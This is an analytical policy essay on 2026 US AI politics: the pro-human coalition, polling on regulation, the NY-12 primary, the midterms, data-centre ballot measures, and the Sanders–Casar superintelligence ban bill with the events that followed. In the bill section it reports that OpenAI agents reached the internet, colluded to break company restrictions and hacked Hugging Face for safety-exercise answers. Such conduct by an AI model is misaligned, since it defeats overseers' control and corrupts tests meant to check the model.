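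The Future of Life Institute gave this alliance a name and a public platform by announcing a "Pro-Human Assembly" for 15 September 2026. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, and Steve Bannon were due to take part. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic over safety fears, was to speak in person. Other scheduled speakers included Senator Blackburn, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, Alex Bores, Weingarten, two Hollywood actors, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and the president of an association of evangelical churches.

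Bannon told Axios that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers and "put the nation and mankind in jeopardy". Sanders had spent much of the previous year on a speaking tour against oligarchy. Both men already blamed oligarchs, so the organisers could connect their arguments without persuading either man of anything new.

The label "pro-human" has advantages over "AI safety". It describes campaigners by what they favour rather than what they fear, as "doomer" does, and few opponents want to call themselves anti-human. A grieving parent, a bishop with theological concerns and a researcher warning about extinction can all use it. But it doesn't specify a remedy, and the speakers wanted quite different ones. Bores had written a law requiring safety plans, while Sanders and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence that same month.

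The event put moderates and radicals in front of the same audience, and its organiser was also PauseAI's largest funder. Leicht's worry about guilt by association would apply most strongly here. But with Sanders, a Republican senator and an archbishop on the programme, opponents would find it harder to dismiss the whole group as fringe. Nobody seems to have measured which impression people took away.

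Both halves of the alliance were also less solid than they appeared on stage. A group called Humans First says it represents conservatives and the MAGA base, but Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) cites a source close to the administration who said nobody in the group had any access or influence in the White House. Casar was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, where the two groups had worked together before. That partnership is narrower than "pro-human" implies, and may be easier to turn into votes.

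Populists of both parties agree most readily about children. One of the speakers, Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, warned that parents would not accept "a bad AI law" in exchange for a good one on children's online safety. Her fear was reasonable, since the compromise that Blackburn briefly accepted in 2025 offered exceptions for child safety in return for a ban on other state AI laws.

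Groups that agree on protecting children still disagree about how to do it. Gage reports that Fairplay, Encode and the youth group Design It For Us want a legal duty of care and age checks. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Fight for the Future call age checks an ID checkpoint for the whole internet. The Center for Democracy and Technology signed a letter opposing age checks with Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group that usually opposes regulation.

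### Tests of the arguments

The largest recent experiment suggests that the reasons given for regulating AI affect public opinion less than expected, which weakens the case for campaigners to lead with any one of them. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each person compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put innovation or safety first, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

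People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than proposals that put innovation first. That was about four times the gap on either of the other two features. Since people had to pick one proposal from each pair, a 12-point gap means that they chose safety proposals about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. Some pairs offered the same objective twice, which dilutes the result. If the computer assigned objectives independently, half the pairs did, and the safety proposal won about 62 percent of the time when the two really competed:

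0.56 = (0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × *p*), so *p* = 0.62

The preference for safety was about as strong for AI at work as for AI in policing and war. It did not depend on whether people were left- or right-wing, but it was stronger among those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. For workplace AI, people showed no clear preference for government over company control, which is awkward for unions.

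"Safety" in this experiment meant public safety, which people could interpret according to their own fears. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about a predatory chatbot would both have chosen the safety proposal. The result supports using a broad label, but it doesn't show which meaning of "safety" attracted support.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds (2025)* reports that survey respondents who trusted companies to develop AI safely were less supportive of regulation, while those who trusted the government to regulate AI were more supportive. Support for slowing AI down was strongly related to support for banning some kinds of AI, and trust and perceived risk predicted both. Lundgren and Tallberg, by contrast, found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulation. They asked different questions in seven countries, so the two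 results could both be right. Neither study experimentally changed people's trust in companies, so they can't show that attacks on corporate power win people over.

People readily agree with warnings about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70 percent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40 percent agreed with the same statement. But people can agree with a statement without giving anything up, and Trippenbach and colleagues report that everyday subjects such as jobs raise concern more.

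None of these studies compared extinction, jobs, children and corporate power as reasons to support the same rule. A useful test would give each randomly chosen group one reason, ask about a specific policy such as annual audits, and then ask whether the subject would affect their vote. Campaigners who say their own frame works best are mostly relying on evidence that it raises concern, which is easier than changing votes.

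### The New York primary

The most expensive contest over AI regulation in the 2026 cycle was in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, ran in the eight-candidate Democratic primary on 23 June. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the race as a proxy fight between two wings of Silicon Valley. Gage breaks down the spending by committee.

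| Committee | Backers | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First network | $15.0 million for Bores |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who invested in Anthropic | $3.4 million for Bores |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street | $2.5 million for Bores |
| Guardrails Alliance | Technology workers and educators' unions | $0.4 million for Bores |
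| Think Big | Leading the Future network | $8.2 million against Bores |

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 percent to 35. His supporters had outspent the industry's committee by 2.6 to 1, so Gage treats the race as evidence of the limits of AI money in general. Her ratio leaves out about $10 million that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave to a group supporting Lasher, his former aide. Including it narrows the gap to $21.3 million for Bores against $18.2 million for Lasher.

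The result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted AI regulated, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The funders disagreed about regulation much more than the two leading candidates did. Even Leading the Future said it favoured rules, as long as Congress wrote them. Bores had warned that the spending would scare other legislators away from the subject, which was probably its purpose. He later said it had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". At least one state was not deterred, as the governor of Illinois signed its audit law the month after the primary.

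### What the money bought in November

The November elections went badly for the industry's candidates. As Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported, Democrats won control of Congress and the committees that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Gage sorts the results by camp:

- Leading the Future entered three competitive races, backed a Republican in each and lost all three. It won in safe seats and in Florida's 25th district, where it backed a Democrat.
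- The Public First network backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who took the San Francisco seat that Pelosi was leaving. Its Republicans mostly lost.
- Two populist committees, Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance, spent against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage scores them "11 for 11".

The populists' score counts Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, twice because he was on both committees' lists. The committees opposed ten people in total, nine of them Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans.

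A wave of that size makes the effect of the money very hard to isolate. If each of those nine Republicans had a 90 percent chance of losing before any AI committee spent a dollar, all nine would lose 39 percent of the time without the spending (0.9 to the ninth power). At 80 percent each, it would still happen 13 percent of the time. The 90 and 80 percent figures are invented, and the resulting odds of nine losses are probably too low, because the same national mood affects every race in a wave. Committees also choose opponents who look beatable, so a perfect record can reflect careful selection.

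Public First's results are the most informative because it supported candidates in both parties while pursuing the same policy aims. The Democrats it supported won and most of the Republicans lost, which suggests that party mattered far more than the candidates' positions on AI. In Florida's 25th district, the networks' usual labels were almost useless to voters, since the "pro-safety" network supported the Republican and the "pro-innovation" network the Democrat.

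The AI committees also spent little in close races, so there was little to measure there. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed the committees' filings for The Intercept. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of his findings, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending went to contested general elections. The most Leading the Future spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, though federal filings showed only $3.2 million of it by 6 November. She lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline".

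Comparing similar districts with and without the committees' advertising would give a better estimate, as would using primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party. Most of the money went to primaries, but a large share of that went to one race, in New York.

### Data centres on the ballot

Public opinion on data centres changed faster than on any other part of the AI debate. In September 2025 Americans were evenly split, with 44 percent in support, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent between two Annenberg polls in 2026, according to PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. Critics complained about electricity bills, water, noise and property values. Both parties saw an opportunity. By early September, campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million on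 advertisements mentioning data centres, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). Levy's *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (2026) describes Trump as perhaps the industry's biggest booster.

On 3 November, voters sided against data centre development in 40 of 41 local contests in ten states. They approved 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped to get them built. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a review requirement. The approved measures included five full bans and twelve partial ones (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Ohio had 21 of the contests (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). In an October poll, 71 percent of Ohioans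 favoured a temporary ban on new construction.

These measures reached the ballot in places where people were already organising around the subject, so the results overstate support in a typical town. Still, 40 wins in 41 is a remarkable record. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, saw little difference in the results between Democratic and Republican areas.

Surveys differ on how much AI and data centres affected people's votes for candidates. In the exit polls, 56 percent of voters called them a crucial or major factor. But in an October NBC poll only 3 percent named data centres as the country's most important issue, and the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI drove 1 percent of votes, last on his list. Much of the gap comes from the questions, because a person can call several issues a major factor but name only one as the most important. CBS News' *Data centers were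 not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre chose Democrats, and that most Republicans also opposed one but still voted for their party.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not. The magazine suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats little contrast to offer. Campaigns may also have run those advertisements in the districts that were hardest to win.

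AI Populists hope that slowing data centre construction will make broader AI policy politically acceptable. The elections don't show that this happened. A town can ban data centres without taking a position on safety plans or audits, and the company can build in the next county. People in Buchanan's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and asked why anyone needed more of them, which is a very different concern from losing control of a superintelligent system. Voters who wanted a crackdown listed AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies, so corporate power was probably a large part of their complaint.

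Tying frontier AI rules to the fight over data centres could also lose them support in Congress. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). The parties' averages were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Ordinary Republicans mostly oppose a data centre near their homes, but their representatives have been defending the industry. To support an audit rule attached to a moratorium, those representatives would have to change sides on both at once.

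## September to December 2026: the superintelligence ban bill and what followed

Most of the anger about AI that reached the ballot in 2026 was directed at data centres, but that autumn the demand to halt advanced AI reached Congress. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September and introduced it on 23 September. Within about three months, six AI companies had promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, and Anthropic had postponed training its next model. A positive radical flank effect could explain this sequence, but so could several other causes, and some of the milder measures were under way before the bill became public.

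The table lists the main events and what each one required anyone to do.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What it bound anyone to do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce the ban bill | Nothing |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic | Nothing |
| 18 September | Chatbot subscribers sue four AI companies | The companies have to answer in court |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar introduce the bill | Nothing unless it becomes law |
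| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Nothing in law; the companies promise controls and audits |
| 29 September | Trump orders a new name for AI | Federal agencies have to say "Super Intelligence" |
| 6 to 11 November | Casar proposes a narrower ban | Nothing; the proposal has no text of its own |
| 30 November | Anthropic delays a model; OpenAI proposes shared limits | Nothing beyond Anthropic's own decision |
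| 3 December | The White House announces audit deadlines | Nothing in law; the companies agree to the dates |

Apart from the lawsuit, only the order on the name had legal force, and it governs vocabulary.

### What the bill would ban

Sanders and Casar presented the ban as a response to things that had already happened. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged that their AI had hacked into other companies' systems. As their main example, Sanders and Casar said that in July more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had found a way onto the internet, sent one another tens of thousands of messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to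 notice. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the agents had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open models, to find answers to an assignment from a safety exercise.

The sponsors also quoted the companies' past promises. Anthropic had said in 2023 that it would pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards, and Meta and OpenAI had made similar statements in 2025. Wiener had similarly defended SB 1047 as a law that held companies to their word. This argument evidently works for a radical demand as well as a moderate one.

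Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the planned bill, set two tests. A system that met either one would be illegal:

- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the American government.

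The first test seems to have become narrower before the bill reached Congress. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the introduced text as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. A model that only matches a competent office worker at many tasks might fall under the September summary but not under the introduced text. Someone would still have to decide which tasks count and which humans to compare the model with.

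The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems that take 10^25 or more computing operations to train. That is a tenth of the threshold in SB 1047 and Biden's order. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The higher threshold would therefore not cover them.

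The bill's pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules, so it has no fixed end date. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who opposed it would have a reason to quickly appoint people who would write lenient rules. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to develop or sell superintelligent systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it. Much of the bill is therefore a licensing scheme, which some supporters of moderate rules might accept on its own.

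The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the firm.

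Casar says in Grabien's *We Should Treat AI as We Treat Biochemical and Nuclear Weapons* that the sponsors modelled the bill on the law against developing nuclear weapons. The comparison explains the prison terms, but the nuclear rules are easier to apply because enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and hard to make. People also agree on what a nuclear bomb is but not on what superintelligence is, and since 29 September the federal government has used the word "superintelligence" for something else.

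### Whether it would ban AI already in use

The bill bans superintelligence and also any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that could lead to superintelligence. Del Schlangen examines this second ban in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). The bill lists six such traits, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, get round restrictions to hack computers, deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and change its own functions.

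Schlangen then compares the list with the press release the sponsors issued when they introduced the bill. In it, they claimed that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the list, so by the sponsors' account the bill would outlaw systems that companies already sell.

The bill's text makes this criticism hard to answer. Sanders could reply that he intends the bill to work this way, because he thinks today's most advanced systems are already beyond their makers' control. But then calling the bill a temporary pause is misleading, since its ban on precursor traits would be permanent and would apply to models that people use now. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of medical breakthroughs. The bill may spare narrow systems, such as a program that reads X-rays, but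 it is less clear that it would spare a general chatbot that can also write code for AI experiments.

Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. In criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an honest mistake would not normally count. The problem is again the definition. If a forbidden trait is anything on the list that "could lead to" superintelligence, a prosecutor could argue that the head of any leading laboratory has heard plenty of warnings and ignored them.

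The word "possess" should worry open-source groups in particular because, read literally, it would cover someone who downloads a capable open model and runs it at home. Petti's complaint that a ban would mean watching who has powerful computers was speculative when he made it, but the bill's wording now gives it some support.

In November Casar proposed a smaller version of the bill. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research. The next day Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X, referring to recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview with the podcast *Machine Gods* released on 11 November, he said a "skinny bill" on RSI would be an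 important priority for the next Congress and might even win Republican votes.

The skinny bill covers a narrower subject than the September bill, but it isn't obviously milder. When the interviewer asked how a ban on recursive self-improvement would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. If METR is right, Anthropic is already using AI to speed up its research considerably. Banning that would affect the company sooner than a ban on superintelligence would.

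Representatives Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, have proposed a much lighter response to the same problem. Their Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) track how far AI is contributing to the development of new AI. This monitoring would also help officials enforce any later ban, because they would need a way to detect violations.

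### Coxon's resignation and the backlash

Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic on 8 September, five days after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, reports that Coxon's posts had 173 million views by 25 September. He also cites polling by Blue Rose Research, which suggested that public attention to AI had risen more in one week than in the previous year.

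Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk then said they supported finding ways to "pace" frontier development. At almost the same time, people on the technology right began a campaign against safety advocates, calling them doomers and "woke" and linking them to effective altruism. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Trump wrote that fears of AI taking over the world were a hoax.

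Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' conduct, tried to find out who was behind this. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts that were spreading the criticism, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", attacking METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and each spiked just after the resignation.

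Many of the most active accounts belonged to the industry's political groups or people close to them. Johnston names Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes regulation and does not disclose its donors. He also names the White House and the *All-In* podcast, which has ties to the White House. Some of the most active accounts had no known connection to the industry, and a few belonged to left-wing critics who think companies use talk of danger to advertise their products.

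This is good evidence that organisations with industry money took part and gave the criticism a larger audience. The evidence that their money caused the backlash is much weaker. Johnston picked accounts because they were spreading the narrative, so his sample can't show what share of all the criticism came from the industry. Criticism would also be expected to rise suddenly if people were simply annoyed by a famous resignation. Evidence of payments, shared drafts or a leaked briefing would settle the question. Johnston suspects that some tabloid articles were planted, but says only that they look that way.

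The critics have a point about the other side's money. Johnston writes that many well-funded groups are trying to put warnings about AI in front of the public, though he gives no total. Anthropic is a large donor to the nonprofit behind Public First, and "pro-safety" committees outspent their rivals in the elections. But that money supports conflicting aims. Anthropic's donations mostly helped candidates who favour moderate rules, while the Future of Life Institute's support goes partly to PauseAI, which wants to stop Anthropic's main business. Anyone who claims that AI companies bought the whole movement to entrench themselves would have to explain why the companies would fund people who want to shut them down.

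Critics targeted METR even though it does not campaign for a ban. It tests models and publishes estimates, the kind of work an audit rule would require. Johnston thinks critics turned on it because of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which Amodei argued for slowing down. This was guilt by association, and it did not depend on anything in the Sanders and Casar bill. If opponents can attach "doomer" to the people who would carry out an audit, moderates gain little from looking reasonable next to more radical colleagues.

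### The White House accord and its deadlines

Trump had spent September resisting calls for oversight. On 29 September he hosted the heads of the leading AI companies and signed an accord with them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business agreed to internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes four layers of controls and audits. Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, states that the accord creates no legally binding rules.

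At the same event, Trump supported the rapid expansion of data centres and said he would set up a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

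The promise had some force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A firm that publicly promised audits and then skipped them would run some risk. The White House was also considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). Companies that expect regulation may start complying before it takes effect.

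On 3 December the administration gave the six companies until 31 December to form the internal safety teams and hire the outside auditors they had agreed to, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors a month before anyone has settled what the auditors should check.

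Companies also choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, but those auditors follow published standards, and an American regulator inspects them. The AI auditors will at first have no such standards or inspections. Illinois will require annual audits by law, but not until 2028. An audit that begins a year or more earlier could be useful even if it is weaker, provided the auditors can publish what they find, though nothing obliges the companies to let them.

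### Calling all AI "Super Intelligence"

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) calls it an official rebranding. He had explained the idea a week earlier, complaining that the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call. In the same remarks, he said whoever won superintelligence would win the race with China.

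The order doesn't affect the Sanders and Casar bill. An executive order cannot rewrite a bill's definitions, so if the ban passed, a court would apply the definitions in the bill. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the order doesn't change the definition of AI in existing law either.

The order could still make the ban harder to pass. Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system far beyond any that exists, but in government documents the word now covers a chatbot that answers questions about tax forms. A voter who hears that two lawmakers want to ban superintelligence could reasonably conclude that they want to ban the software on her phone. Pollsters will also have trouble interpreting answers to "Should Congress ban superintelligence?", because they now depend on which meaning the respondent has learned. Entman's warning about accepted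 terms applies here, since anyone who uses the researchers' meaning has to explain it.

Reagan similarly adopted the nuclear freeze movement's language about nuclear war and used it to promote a different policy. There is no evidence that Trump chose the word to blunt the bill, and the reason he gave was unrelated to it. But Sanders and Casar had announced their ban almost three weeks before he explained the change, so his staff must have noticed the overlap.

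The renaming may also backfire, because if officials call today's AI Super Intelligence, campaigners can answer that the government admits such systems already exist. So far the ban's supporters have mostly kept their own term. Casar's "Ban RSI" avoids the problem, although he seems to have chosen it because of METR's estimate.

### The companies' proposals and the antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slower development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

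The subscribers argue that a slowdown harms customers by leaving them with worse products, just as an agreement between two bakeries to make less bread would harm theirs. The suit may well fail, because public statements of support fall well short of an agreement, but it still gives companies a reason to be careful about what they promise one another. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asked experts about the problem. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

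On 30 November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own capabilities research.

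The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Delaying one stage achieves little if researchers carry on with the others, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. The delay is still more than the 2023 open letter got from any leading laboratory.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model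 predicts text, to set the limits. Kaplan replied four days later that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that using it would push companies to seek gains through reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results.

Anthropic's delay is one company's decision, so it carries little antitrust risk and Anthropic can reverse it at any time. OpenAI's limits depend on an agreement among competitors, which is what the subscribers are suing over. A law would remove that antitrust risk, because companies that obey a rule set by Congress are not conspiring. The lawsuit therefore gives companies that sincerely want to slow down a reason to ask for regulation, and gives the others an excuse to do nothing until regulation arrives.

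### Whether the ban made milder measures easier

If the proposed ban had helped moderates, a senator might have called audits the sensible alternative to the Sanders bill, or a company might have said it signed the accord to avoid something worse. No legislator, official or company seems to have said anything like this in public.

The closest example comes from Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. When Sanders and Casar introduced the bill, he said they deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right". A moderate invites contrast with radicals by praising their concern and declining their remedy, as Steinhauser did here. The bill gave him something to compare his position with, but he already held that position. On 2 September, the day before Sanders and Casar announced the ban, he had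 called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents.

The backers of other mild measures named different causes or acted earlier:

- On 23 July members of both parties introduced a House bill for audits and transparency reports, which they drew from a broader AI bill (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it).
- A "kill switch" bill, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, appeared in the House on the same day. It followed the OpenAI hack, as Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reports.
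- The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to slow automated AI development when necessary.
- Newsom signed an order on 18 September to speed up a California law on independent oversight of AI companies, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan four days later. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes this activity to possible presidential candidates who want to look serious about AI.

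There is equally little evidence that the ban turned people against regulation in general. The federal government already officially opposed new AI regulators. According to Forkast, at a meeting co-hosted by American officials on 1 and 2 September, all the G20 governments endorsed principles that advised against creating regulatory bodies specifically for AI. Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme" to control AI in the week Sanders introduced the bill, and then signed an accord that included outside audits. Schlangen's article, the most detailed attack on the ban, concentrates on the bill's drafting.

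Public statements are a poor guide to private reasoning. A company's lawyers may well have told its board that an accord would look better than a Department of Artificial Intelligence, and neither the lawyers nor the board would want to make that public. Elmore described this kind of bargaining in the animal welfare movement.

Such bargaining needs a believable threat, which the ban was not in September. Fortune thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on less sweeping rules. The Democrats' victory in November improves its chances only slightly. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Casar's Progressive Caucus has more than 100 members (Birenbaum, 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*), and not all of them have endorsed the ban. The state laws that companies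 already have to obey gave them a better reason to want a mild national arrangement.

Several employees of AI companies signed statements in favour of the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself. This complicates the idea of a radical flank, because the people with the most radical demand in Congress had allies inside the companies they wanted to stop.

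### The other explanations

The break-ins are the most plausible reason officials acted. The kill switch bill appeared soon after OpenAI disclosed the hack, and the accord included protections against AI getting into systems without permission. Sanders and Casar also cited the break-ins as their reason for the ban. If the break-ins led to both the radical ban bill and the moderate measures, the two would have arrived together even if neither influenced the other. GPT-4 makes it hard to measure the effect of the 2023 pause letter for the same reason.

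Faster AI progress explains the November events better than the September ones. Casar's post came one day after METR published its estimate. Employees at the companies had asked for help with pacing in July, before the ban or the resignation, which suggests they had already noticed the acceleration.

The election probably affected the timing. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the vote, when AI had just become much more prominent in the news, and ambitious governors had their own reasons to act quickly. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) found lawmakers divided over AI even within their own parties in mid-September, so an agreement with company executives was much easier to reach than a law. But the election can't explain why the administration set its audit deadlines a month after the vote, or why Anthropic announced its delay that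 same week.

The companies' interests best explain the form the measures took. Voluntary audits cost little, and Mark Zuckerberg spoke at the White House about the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. At the same meeting, the companies got presidential support for data centres, which many nearby residents opposed. Casar objected that promises based on a firm's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He is right about medicines and aircraft, though both industries had accidents and voluntary standards before strong regulators.

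Most of what followed the ban bill would probably have happened without it. The bill may have added some pressure, and it gave groups like Steinhauser's a position to distance themselves from, but the only evidence for a larger effect is the timing.

Unfinished bills will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce the ban. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and repeated his demand for a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek. Casar will lead the Progressive Caucus for another term and meet weekly with the incoming speaker, Hakeem Jeffries. Casar can use those meetings to press for the full ban or the skinny bill, and Jeffries will have the July audit bill as a milder alternative to both.
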